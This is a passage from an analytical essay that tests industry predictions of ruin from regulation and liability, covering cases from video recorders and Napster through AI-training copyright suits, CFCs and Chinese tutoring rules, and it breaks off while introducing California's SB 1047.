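A witness who denied that video recorders harmed Hollywood told a Senate committee in September 1986 that videocassettes would bring the film industry $1.8 billion that year (Los Angeles Times, 1986). According to Film Fetish, a movie website, Americans spent $4.4 billion buying and renting tapes in 1986 and $3.8 billion at movie theaters. If both sources are right, the film industry received about 41 cents of every dollar customers spent on tapes. Neither source is ideal, and the first figure was a forecast by an interested witness, but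 an industry that recorders were destroying would not have had a new source of income anywhere near this size.

The Senate witness also explained why so few people copied the films they rented. A rental cost as little as $1, while renting a film and buying a blank tape to copy it cost $6 to $8. Copying does the most damage when it is cheaper than buying, which was not the case for video.

### File sharing

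Napster, a free program launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The copies were free and sounded almost as good as the CD, and record companies did not yet sell downloads of most of their music.

The industry had predicted ruin before. In the 1980s British record companies campaigned against cassettes under the slogan "Home Taping Is Killing Music", but CDs then brought them years of growth. Anyone who judged the industry only by that false alarm would have taken its warnings about Napster too lightly.

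The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, saying that it reduced CD sales and would spoil the market for paid downloads. Napster's lawyers replied that the order the companies wanted would in effect close the service, and they were right. After an appeals court upheld most of the companies' case in February 2001, Napster shut down its network that July and filed for bankruptcy in 2002. But file sharing continued on other programs. The record companies won a Supreme Court case against one of these, Grokster, in 2005, and sued thousands of individual users, while their revenue kept falling.

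The table uses figures from the Recording Industry Association of America. The last column adjusts them for inflation.

| Year | US recorded music revenue | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $14.6 billion | About $27 billion |
| 2015 | About $7 billion | About $9 billion |
| 2021 | $15.0 billion | About $17 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion |

Economists have disagreed about how much of the fall file sharing caused, which depends on what sales would have been without it. In 2007 Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf compared downloads of albums with their sales and found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Stan Liebowitz, who compared the published studies in 2016, argued that file sharing could explain the whole decline. Sales may also have fallen because many people had finished replacing their old records with CDs, and because from 2003 Apple sold single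 songs for 99 cents to customers who might once have had to buy the album.

Most of the recovery came from streaming services such as Spotify, which offered nearly all recorded music for a monthly fee and supplied more than four fifths of the industry's US revenue by 2024. They were more convenient than piracy, much as video rental shops had been. The lawsuits may have helped by making piracy riskier, but they had not stopped the decline on their own.

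The record companies' warning was therefore partly right. Their revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell by about two thirds and in 2024 was still about a third below its 1999 level. Few of the industries that objected to safety or pollution rules suffered a comparable loss. But the companies survived, and musicians kept releasing new music. The economist Joel Waldfogel used critics' lists, airplay and sales to measure the quality of new music after Napster and found no sign that it had declined. Legislators could reasonably have judged the warning differently depending on whether they cared more about record companies' income or about having new songs to hear.

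### YouTube and Article 17

In 2016 the European Commission proposed a new copyright directive. Its Article 13, which became Article 17 in the final text, would make websites that host users' uploads do more to keep out copyrighted material. The music industry complained that YouTube paid it too little, because the law then protected YouTube from liability for users' uploads as long as it removed infringing files when told about them.

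The European Parliament adopted a strict version of the article in September 2018. In October YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, warned creators that it threatened to stop millions of people from uploading videos. In the *Financial Times* she argued that no company could accept the financial risk. She said, for example, that YouTube might have to block videos that used the hit song "Despacito" because it had so many rights holders, some of them unknown. YouTube urged its creators to campaign against the article, and a petition collected about five million signatures.

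This claim was about liability rather than the cost of equipment. YouTube already had Content ID, which compares uploads with files supplied by rights holders, so it could not credibly say that filtering was technically impossible. Its stronger argument was that no filter can catch works whose owners have not identified themselves, and that Parliament's version could still make YouTube liable for those works.

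The final directive, adopted in April 2019, dealt with much of that argument. A platform that hosts an unlicensed work can escape liability if it shows that it made "best efforts" both to get permission and to block works for which the owners had supplied the necessary information, and that it acted quickly when notified. New services with annual sales under €10 million have lighter duties. Users keep the right to upload quotations, criticism and parody. The changes were large enough that some music and sports organizations called for the negotiations to stop, because they thought platforms would escape liability too easily.

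Governments had until June 2021 to put the directive into national law, and most were late. Poland challenged Article 17 in the EU's highest court, lost in 2022, and finished only in 2024. People in the EU still upload videos to YouTube, which did not pull out of any EU country, unlike Google News, which left Spain in 2014 over a law on payments to publishers. YouTube's worldwide advertising revenue rose from $11.2 billion in 2018 to $36.1 billion in 2024.

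This outcome refutes any prediction that the law as adopted would end uploading in Europe, but not Wojcicki's claim about the September 2018 version, which never took effect. The lesser harm that critics feared, blocking of lawful videos, is harder to measure. In the first half of 2021, Content ID made more than 700 million copyright claims worldwide. Users disputed fewer than 1 percent of them but won about 60 percent of those disputes, so they successfully challenged roughly two million mistaken claims. Content ID was already making mistakes before Article 17, so these figures can't show how many more the law caused.

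### AI training

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on trillions of words of text, much of it copyrighted. In the United States, the companies' main defense is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original.

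The best-known claim that AI can't do without copyrighted works is in OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) to a House of Lords committee, dated December 5, 2023. OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". This is probably true, because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including blog and forum posts. But a book that OpenAI has paid for is copyrighted too. The evidence lists licensed data as one of OpenAI's three main sources and mentions a deal with the Associated Press. The only alternative to copyrighted material it discusses is training on books and drawings more than a century old. OpenAI explained why AI companies need copyrighted works, but not why they can't pay for any of them.

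The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, had made the stronger claim five weeks earlier. In *Comments of a16z* (2023), sent to the US Copyright Office, it wrote that the cost of actual or potential copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models. The words "or significantly hamper" make the prediction very hard to refute. The firm's reasons are more useful because an official can check them. It said that developers need billions of works, that nobody can identify the owners of many of them, that royalties would come to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that only the largest companies could pay. It also said that investors had put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that this kind of copying was legal. This last argument is about fairness to investors and would hold even if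 every company could afford to pay.

In May 2025 Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and former Meta executive, said that requiring AI companies to ask creators before training on their work would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight". According to International Business Times UK's *Ex-Meta Executive Says Requiring Artist Consent to Train AI Could 'Kill' UK's Tech Sector Overnight*, he began with an important condition: "If you did it in Britain and no one else did it". The headline in The Decoder, an AI news site, omits that condition. Clegg also thought it fair to let artists opt out of training.

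With the condition, Clegg's claim is that production would move abroad. That is plausible for training, because a company can train a model in another country and sell it in Britain. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the AI company Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy. But the rule would not have killed the whole AI industry, because British firms could have kept building products on models trained abroad. British law also already required permission for most commercial training in the country, since its exception for computer analysis of texts covers only non-commercial research. The rule that Clegg said would suddenly kill the industry was therefore close to the existing one, although nobody had enforced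 that much.

### The authors' case against Anthropic

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. On July 17 he allowed the authors to bring a class action on behalf of everyone with rights in the pirated books.

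Even without proof of actual harm, a US court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A week after the class ruling, Anthropic (2025) asked Alsup to pause the case. It described itself as the smallest of the companies facing such suits and warned of "potentially business-threatening" damages that could reach billions of dollars. By the time it petitioned the appeals court, around the end of the month, it was warning of "hundreds of billions of dollars", as quoted in MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors*.

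TechNet (2025) and four other industry groups then extended the claim from one company to all of them, writing in a brief filed on August 7 that the case "threatens an entire industry with ruinous financial liability". They noted that up to seven million claimants, at $150,000 per work, could be owed more than Switzerland's annual output. Seven million awards of that size would total $1.05 trillion. According to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy*, Alsup had already rejected the argument that damages could be too large for a class action, reasoning that a defendant could then escape such a suit by doing enough harm.

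The parties settled within weeks for $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Only about 482,000 books qualified, since the seven million files included duplicates and many books that were ineligible, for example because nobody had registered the copyright in time. Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and rejected objections that the sum was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026).

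Anthropic could afford the settlement. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $13 billion and that its revenue in August had been running at more than $5 billion a year. The settlement was about 12 percent of the new money and 30 percent of a year's revenue at that rate, payable in installments over about two years. The groups had also warned that the class ruling would chill investment in AI. The $13 billion is evidence against that warning, but imperfect evidence, because Anthropic had disclosed in late August that it was settling.

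The original warning may still have been justified. Across 482,000 books, an award of about $27,000 per book, which is within the range for ordinary infringement, would have used up the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised. The total would have been about $360 million at the $750 minimum and $72 billion at $150,000 per book. Anthropic's survival depended on how much a jury would have awarded, and nobody will find out because the case settled. The claim about the whole industry was weaker. The liability came from using pirated copies, so it threatened companies that had done the same, but a company that bought its books had much less to fear from this ruling.

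### Rulings and laws by late 2026

Alsup's ruling on training did not bind other judges. Two days later, in a case authors had brought against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but mainly because the authors had presented so little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, since models can flood the market with competing works. Authors predict ruin from such a flood, but those suing Meta had not supported that prediction with data. They could do so by comparing sales of the kinds of writing AI imitates well with sales of the kinds it imitates badly.

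EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. The Copyright Office had said in May 2025 that some training would be fair use and some would not.

The first US appeals court decision on fair use in AI training went against the AI company, Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a legal search engine on summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. In March 2026 Ross told the court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The court rejected its fair use defense on September 29, as reported in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). By then Ross was out of business. It had shut its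 service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, four years before any judge ruled against it on fair use. The cost of defending a lawsuit can close a small company even if the disputed rule would not.

The judges made a point of saying that the case was not about generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Williams (2026) wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of early November 2026, US courts had still not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work. A large group of cases against OpenAI was before a judge in New York.

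Europe had gone further through legislation. The directive that contains Article 17 also lets companies copy works for computer analysis unless the owners opt out, and since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. The British government proposed a similar opt-out system in December 2024. OpenAI told the government that the UK's leadership in AI depended on its data policy, which is a much weaker claim than impossibility. Only 3 percent of those who answered the government's survey questions supported the proposal, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

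### Is the input indispensable?

Showing that AI companies need copyrighted works doesn't show that paying for them would ruin the companies. Bakeries need flour too, and they buy it. If anything, the more valuable an input is, the more a firm can afford to pay for it. In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He expected them to find a way to pay if they needed the works as much as they said.

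An assessor can start by putting a price on the input. Andreessen Horowitz's estimate of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year depends almost entirely on the price per work, which the firm did not state. If there are five billion works, a total of $50 billion a year means $10 for each, which may be too little for a novel but is far too high for a hotel review. At ten cents each, the total would be $500 million.

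In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for three years' use, split equally between author and publisher. The table applies this and other prices to the books in the Anthropic settlement and to the seven million in the industry groups' brief. The $20 price for a printed copy is an assumption.

| Price per book | 482,000 books | 7 million books |
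|---|---|---|
| Printed copy, $20 | $9.6 million | $140 million |
| Lowest statutory award, $750 | $360 million | $5.3 billion |
| Anthropic settlement, about $3,100 | $1.5 billion | $22 billion |
| HarperCollins license, $5,000 | $2.4 billion | $35 billion |
| Highest statutory award, $150,000 | $72 billion | $1.05 trillion |

The totals differ by a factor of thousands, so a claim that "paying for books" would ruin the industry means little until the speaker says which payment they mean. The first row is a real option under Alsup's ruling, which held that Anthropic acted legally when it also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Other judges may disagree, in which case a license would be necessary.

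Existing licenses are the best evidence that owners will sell. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the New York court that "robust licensing markets" for AI training exist. It has an obvious interest in saying so, because lost license fees can count as harm to the market. EFF, a digital rights group that has warned of "crushing copyright liability" for AI, argues that the law should not count those fees. Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) explains that the trial judge in the Ross case did count harm to a market for training data. An official who only wants to know whether companies can buy the works can ask to see the contracts without resolving that dispute. The contract prices may be misleading, though, since a company may pay partly to avoid a lawsuit.

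A few contracts with large publishers don't show that a company could license everything. Both a16z and Clegg doubted that anyone could find all the owners. The Anthropic settlement is a partial test of this, because lawyers had to find the owners of hundreds of thousands of books by thousands of authors. Owners had claimed about 91 percent of the books by July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). This is strong evidence that licensing registered books is practical, but it doesn't apply to forum posts, which have no registry and whose authors often use invented names.

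The assessor should then look for substitutes and ask how much worse the product would be with them. In June 2025 researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or openly licensed. They trained two small models on it, which performed about as well as models of similar size that Meta had trained on unlicensed text in 2023. So models can be trained without unlicensed works, but these two were far behind the best models of 2025, and nobody had shown that the method would work at the largest scale. Another substitute is text written by AI. The Copyright Alliance (2025) warns that undermining licensing would discourage human authors and leave future models to learn from more and more of this synthetic text.

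A proposed substitute may also fail in practice. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have built its search engine from the court opinions it already had, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. One could test this by building a search engine from the opinions alone and measuring how often it found the right case. Ross could not have paid more for the summaries, because Thomson Reuters, its competitor, had refused it a license. When the only owner of an input won't sell, a claim that the input is indispensable matters much more.

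Finally, the assessor should ask which firms could still afford to buy the 482,000 books. At $5,000 a title, they would cost $2.4 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic raised in September 2025. A start-up with $20 million could buy only 4,000 of them, even if it spent all its money. Andreessen Horowitz's prediction that smaller firms would be shut out is therefore much more credible than its prediction that liability might kill AI development. It also calls for a different remedy, such as having lawmakers set fees as a share of revenue. At 2 percent, a start-up with sales of $1 million would owe $20,000, and a company with sales of $5 billion would owe $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz objects that such a scheme would collect huge sums for owners nobody can find. That is a reason to begin with books and recorded music, whose owners are easier to trace, and to exclude material such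 as hotel reviews.

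## Cases in which the warning came true

The exhaust limits of the 1970s ended the American lead additive business, though not carmaking. Catalytic converters need unleaded gasoline, so every car fitted with one reduced the market for lead additives. A collection of true warnings can't show how common they are, and neither can a collection of false alarms, but the true ones can show what to look for.

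### Rules meant to end a product

Refiners added tetraethyl lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. The EPA required larger filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline starting in 1974 and limited the lead in leaded gasoline. It lowered that limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 between June 1985 and January 1986. Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles starting in 1996. Refiners replaced lead by processing crude oil differently and using other additives.

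Ethyl Corporation, the best-known producer of lead additives, survived the decline of leaded gasoline. It had bought other chemical businesses and a life insurer, and its successor, NewMarket, had sales of nearly $2.8 billion in 2024, mostly from fuel and lubricant additives. Octel, which made lead additives in England, kept selling them abroad, later under the name Innospec. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Someone who predicted in 1985 that regulation would end leaded gasoline for cars would have been right, but worldwide it took 36 years.

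The effect of regulation on the asbestos industry is harder to isolate, because lawsuits and customers' fears arose at the same time. The United States used about 800,000 metric tons of asbestos in 1973 and less than 50,000 in 1990. Most of that decline happened before EPA issued a nearly complete ban in 1989, and an appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. In 2024, EPA banned chrysotile, the only type still in use, and gave chlorine manufacturers at least five years to replace it.

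Lawsuits did more damage to the companies than the ban. Johns-Manville, the largest US asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 with about 16,500 suits pending. Stephen Carroll and colleagues at the research institute RAND counted at least 73 companies that asbestos claims had helped bankrupt by 2004. Bankruptcy didn't always close a company. Manville, which also made fiberglass insulation, was healthy enough by 2001 for Berkshire Hathaway to buy it.

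John Rainey, the president of American Asbestos Textile, predicted in 1972 that the two-fiber limit would close the company. The limit took effect in 1976, and the company, renamed Amatex, was still operating in 1982, when asbestos lawsuits drove it into bankruptcy. By then it was also spinning asbestos yarn in Mexico, so the limit may have pushed some of its work abroad. Anyone who checked only whether the company had failed would wrongly count Rainey's prediction as correct.

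### How DuPont outlived CFCs

CFCs are gases once used to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays. In 1975 DuPont, which had more than half of US production capacity, said that the industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed more than 200,000 people. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company came to support the end of its own product. European producers stayed pessimistic for longer. ChemSec's *Cry Wolf* quotes their trade association's prediction of "smaller firms going out of business" and cites an industry claim that no alternatives would "become available in the foreseeable future".

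The claim about alternatives was self-fulfilling as long as CFCs stayed legal. DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the others cost too much. Customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale, so in the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding the research. No commercial substitute was available at that point, mainly because nobody had a reason to make one.

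CFCs had become a poor business. US makers of aerosol sprays had largely abandoned them in the 1970s, which left producers with too much capacity, and for more than a decade prices rose no faster than inflation. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, DuPont expected strict US rules and decided to support international limits. It thought substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs and that few competitors could make them. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs.

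Most customers could bear the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of what they sold. If a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFC, replacing it with a gas that costs ten times as much adds $18, or 3 percent.

DuPont still resisted deep cuts for a while. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes a letter of March 4, 1988, in which the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

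In 1988, company officials said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont introduced its first Suva refrigerants in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. The cost forecasts were also too high. In 1988 EPA expected that halving CFC production would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the estimate had dropped to $2.45, even though the goal was now to eliminate production by 1996.

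Governments did end the CFC business, but most of the jobs that DuPont had mentioned in 1975 did not depend on CFCs themselves. People kept buying refrigerators and air conditioners, which now used other gases. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC sales when electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe identify the main losers as small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not compete in the new chemicals.

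### Tutoring in China

On July 24, 2021, China published rules that required tutoring companies to become nonprofits if they taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education. The rules also barred these companies from raising money on the stock market and from teaching those subjects on weekends and holidays, when most pupils had time for lessons. Companies could not comply by spending more, because the rules prohibited making a profit from this tutoring.

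When a draft of the rules leaked the day before, the US-listed shares of New Oriental and TAL Education, two of the largest companies, fell by 54 and 71 percent. Within days both companies told investors to expect a material adverse effect on their school tutoring. The share prices and the companies' reports to investors both agreed with the gloomiest reading of the rules, which is the result we should expect from the investor check when a threat is real.

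According to the education ministry, the number of tutoring centers for school subjects fell 92 percent, from about 124,000 to 9,728, by February 2022. The ministry had an interest in reporting success. Many parents still wanted lessons, and some teachers carried on illegally in private homes, often at higher prices.

New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, wrote in January 2022 that the company had dismissed 60,000 people and that its revenue had fallen by 80 percent. Annual revenue fell less sharply, from $4.3 billion in the year to May 2021 to $3.0 billion two years later, and reached $4.9 billion in the year to May 2025. The company had expanded into preparation for foreign exams, classes outside the school curriculum and grocery sales by live video. It could pay for this expansion because it had several billion dollars in cash, which neighborhood tutoring centers lacked.

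A forecast that the rules would end for-profit tutoring in school subjects would therefore have been correct, although New Oriental itself survived. The government wanted the closures, as was the case with some of the losses under the GDPR.

### Vaccine makers and lawsuits

Liability can threaten an industry without any new rule, since a court can order a company to pay for harm from products it sold years ago. The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). In the early 1980s many American parents came to believe that the pertussis component had caused brain damage, and sued. According to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, DTP manufacturers faced nine suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

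Two of the three US manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Courts were unlikely to award anywhere near that much, as with the largest totals in the Anthropic copyright case, but even 1 percent of it would have equaled two years' sales. By December 1984 the vaccine was so scarce that federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. In 1986 Lederle raised its price to about $11 a dose and said that about $8 was for liability.

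Congress responded that year with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. A tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove the manufacturer was at fault. The fund has since paid out more than $5 billion. People have to apply to it before suing, and the Act limits what they can sue for, which removed much of the threat to manufacturers.

Companies also had reason to stop making vaccines because profits were low and governments bought many of the doses. The number of US manufacturers fell by at least a third between the late 1960s and 1980, before most of the DTP suits, and continued to fall after the Act, so liability does not explain the whole decline. But it is the most convincing explanation for the DTP shortage, because manufacturers left the DTP market just as suits over that vaccine multiplied.

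### Light aircraft

US manufacturers of small planes made a similar argument, and the evidence for it is more mixed. The table shows the manufacturers' association's figures for shipments of new general aviation aircraft, which include business jets.

| Year | Aircraft shipped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 | Peak year |
| 1982 | 4,266 | Recession |
| 1986 | 1,495 | Cessna stops making piston-engine planes |
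| 1994 | 928 | Congress limits liability |
| 2000 | 2,816 | Cessna has been making piston planes again since 1996 |
| 2007 | 3,279 | Highest year since the law |

The industry's annual liability payments rose from about $24 million in the late 1970s to about $210 million in the mid-1980s. Divided by the number of new planes, the payments rose from roughly $1,400 to $100,000 per plane. A new Cessna trainer cost much less than $100,000, so manufacturers could not recover the whole amount by raising its price.

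Manufacturers' payments for accidents grew only about ninefold, but the cost per new plane grew more than seventyfold because shipments collapsed in the same period. Small planes fly for decades, so manufacturers were using the sales of a few new planes to pay for accidents in tens of thousands of old ones. A fall in demand for any reason raised the cost per new plane.

Shipments of new planes had already dropped by 76 percent between 1978 and 1982, when interest rates and fuel prices were high. Buyers could also choose from a huge stock of used planes that did much the same job. Later in the decade, Congress ended a tax credit that had encouraged companies to buy aircraft.

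The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna's chief executive, Russ Meyer, had promised to resume making piston planes if the law passed, and the company built a new factory in Kansas to do so. This is good evidence that liability had kept Cessna out of the market. But shipments never again reached a fifth of the 1978 figure. Because the law still allowed suits over newer planes, the partial recovery can't show exactly how much of the decline liability caused, but it suggests that liability alone does not explain most of it.

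Cessna kept making business jets throughout. The same lawsuit costs that were ruinous for a cheap training plane could be a small percentage of the price of a jet.

### Threats to leave a country

A company can also say that it will withdraw a service from one country. This is a narrower claim than ruin, and often an easier one to test. Suppose a service earns a profit *π* in the country, a new law would cost the company *c* there, and giving in would cost it *s* in other countries that copied the law. Ignoring the cost of closing down, the company gains by withdrawing if

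*π* < *c* + *s*.

If a search engine earns $1 billion a year in a country and the law would cost it $150 million, it should leave only if complying would also cost it more than $850 million a year elsewhere. If a service earns nothing directly, even a small payment makes leaving worthwhile.

Google News in Spain carried no advertising. A 2014 law required news aggregators to pay publishers for showing extracts, and publishers could not waive the payment even if they wanted the traffic. Google closed the service that December but kept its search engine running in Spain. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil later estimated that visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8 to 14 percent. Google News returned in June 2022, after Spain had changed the law to let publishers negotiate individually.

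In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a bill that would make it and Facebook pay for news. Mel Silva, Google's head in Australia, told senators that the bill would leave "no real choice but to stop making Google search available", according to DW's *Google threatens to block search engine in Australia* (2021). Silva also said that Google handled 95 percent of Australian internet searches. That share gave the threat force because almost everyone would notice a withdrawal, but it also made the threat expensive to carry out, since Google took in more than A$4 billion a year from advertising in Australia.

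Silva had specified "this version of the code". InnovationAus describes a last-minute change that let Google and Meta, then called Facebook, avoid forced arbitration under the final law if they already had deals with news companies. Google stayed. The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022) reports that Google had made 23 deals and Meta 13, and that the government had not subjected any platform to the arbitration rules. It also cites an estimate by Rod Sims, a former competition regulator, that the deals had provided more than A$200 million. Because the government softened the code, nobody can know whether Google would have left under the first version, but it could clearly afford to pay for news.

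Facebook carried out its threat to block news in Australia, but only for about a week in February 2021, while it negotiated changes to the bill. Facebook itself stayed open, so the company gave up much less than Google would have by withdrawing its search engine.

Meta has carried out the same threat for longer in Canada. The Online News Act became law there in June 2023, and that summer Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in the country. The government had estimated that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year, which the company could easily have paid. But Meta said that news was less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Removing it did the business little harm and avoided setting an expensive precedent for other countries. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found after a year that news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement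 on the two platforms, while Canadians' use of Facebook had hardly changed.

Google instead agreed to pay C$100 million in return for an exemption. The government had estimated Google's share at C$172 million a year. The agreement runs for five years and expires in 2029, according to howardalaw's blog post *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026).

Meta was still blocking news in early December 2026, though some Canadian Press stories reached its platforms through small outlets. In January the government said it had "no intention" of repealing or changing the law (Osman and Patriquin, *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*, 2026). But in November Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that the government and Meta had been close to a deal before US trade talks collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news and sought commercial deals with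 publishers in exchange for an exemption, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). On December 2 the trade union Unifor urged the government to reject any deal that did not pay publishers fairly. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), it argued that anything below Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backward.

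Australia has tried to stop platforms from avoiding payment by removing news. In August 2026 its parliament passed a levy of 2.5 percent on the local advertising revenue of large search and social media platforms, whether or not they carry news. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) explains that platforms can reduce the levy by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Deals with large publishers count at 150 percent of their value and deals with smaller ones at 200 percent, but no single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy.

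A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue would owe A$25 million. It could cancel the levy by making deals worth about A$16.7 million with large publishers, or A$12.5 million with smaller ones. Blocking news would not reduce the levy. To escape it without making deals, the platform would have to give up most of its Australian advertising business, and a threat to do that is much less believable than a threat to block news.

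### What the true warnings share

The lack of a substitute is a poor guide to which warnings are true. Producers said that CFCs had no alternatives, and GM said in 1970 that it did not know how to build a clean enough car, but engineers solved both problems once the law required it. The producers of lead additives lost their market because refiners found substitutes. An assessor needs to ask who would sell the substitute, since DuPont could make substitute refrigerants for its old customers but its smaller competitors could not.

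A better sign is that the company's revenue comes from what the rule prohibits, as it did with school tutoring and lead additives. By contrast, the vinyl chloride limit changed how factories made PVC but let them keep selling it, and the GDPR let websites keep selling ads. This test separates the true warnings from the false alarms fairly well, though partly by definition, since an enforced ban on a product ends its legal sale. What happens to the companies depends on their cash, their other products and how much time they get.

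Makers of asbestos, vaccines and light aircraft all faced unlimited liability, but so do carmakers, and they have survived it for decades. Liability is most dangerous when likely awards are large compared with sales, when insurers won't cover them, and when they concern products already sold, because the company can't avoid them by changing what it does now. Anthropic's liability for pirated books was also for past conduct, but the company could afford to settle. YouTube's complaint about Article 17 mainly concerned future uploads, so lawmakers could reduce the risk by changing the text.

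A company is more likely to leave a small market, but the market's size is little guide to whether the law would ruin the company. Google closed Google News in Spain and Meta dropped news in Canada because they had little to lose, and both companies prospered. An official should have been skeptical of OpenAI's 2023 remark about leaving the EU, because the EU is a far larger market. Officials need to compare the cost of the law with the income from the particular service, since a company may be able to drop one feature and keep the rest.

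In several of the cases where the warning came true, companies also took action that cost them money. Two vaccine manufacturers and Cessna stopped production before Congress changed the law, whereas GM was preparing to mass-produce converters when it warned of a complete stoppage. Stopping production is more convincing than a letter because the company loses sales, but it doesn't prove that the company can't afford the rule. Facebook won changes to an Australian bill after blocking news there for a week, which showed only that it could manage without news for that long.

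## What AI companies and investors have said about safety rules, and what followed

The AI industry's best-known threat to leave a market lasted two days. On May 24, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Europe that the then-current draft of the EU's AI Act "would be overregulating". Altman said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations", as quoted in DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The reason Altman gave, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Backtracks on Talk of Abandoning Europe*, was that "there are technical limits to what's possible". By May 26 Altman had written that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

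Altman's claim was conditional and concerned one company in one market, and he did not say which provision OpenAI might be unable to meet. He also said he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back". That June, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers. OpenAI still sells ChatGPT throughout the EU, so it can evidently operate under the final Act, but the draft that worried Altman never took effect.

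### The campaign against SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a California bill called SB 1047. It covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and keep the ability to shut down any copy they controlled. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

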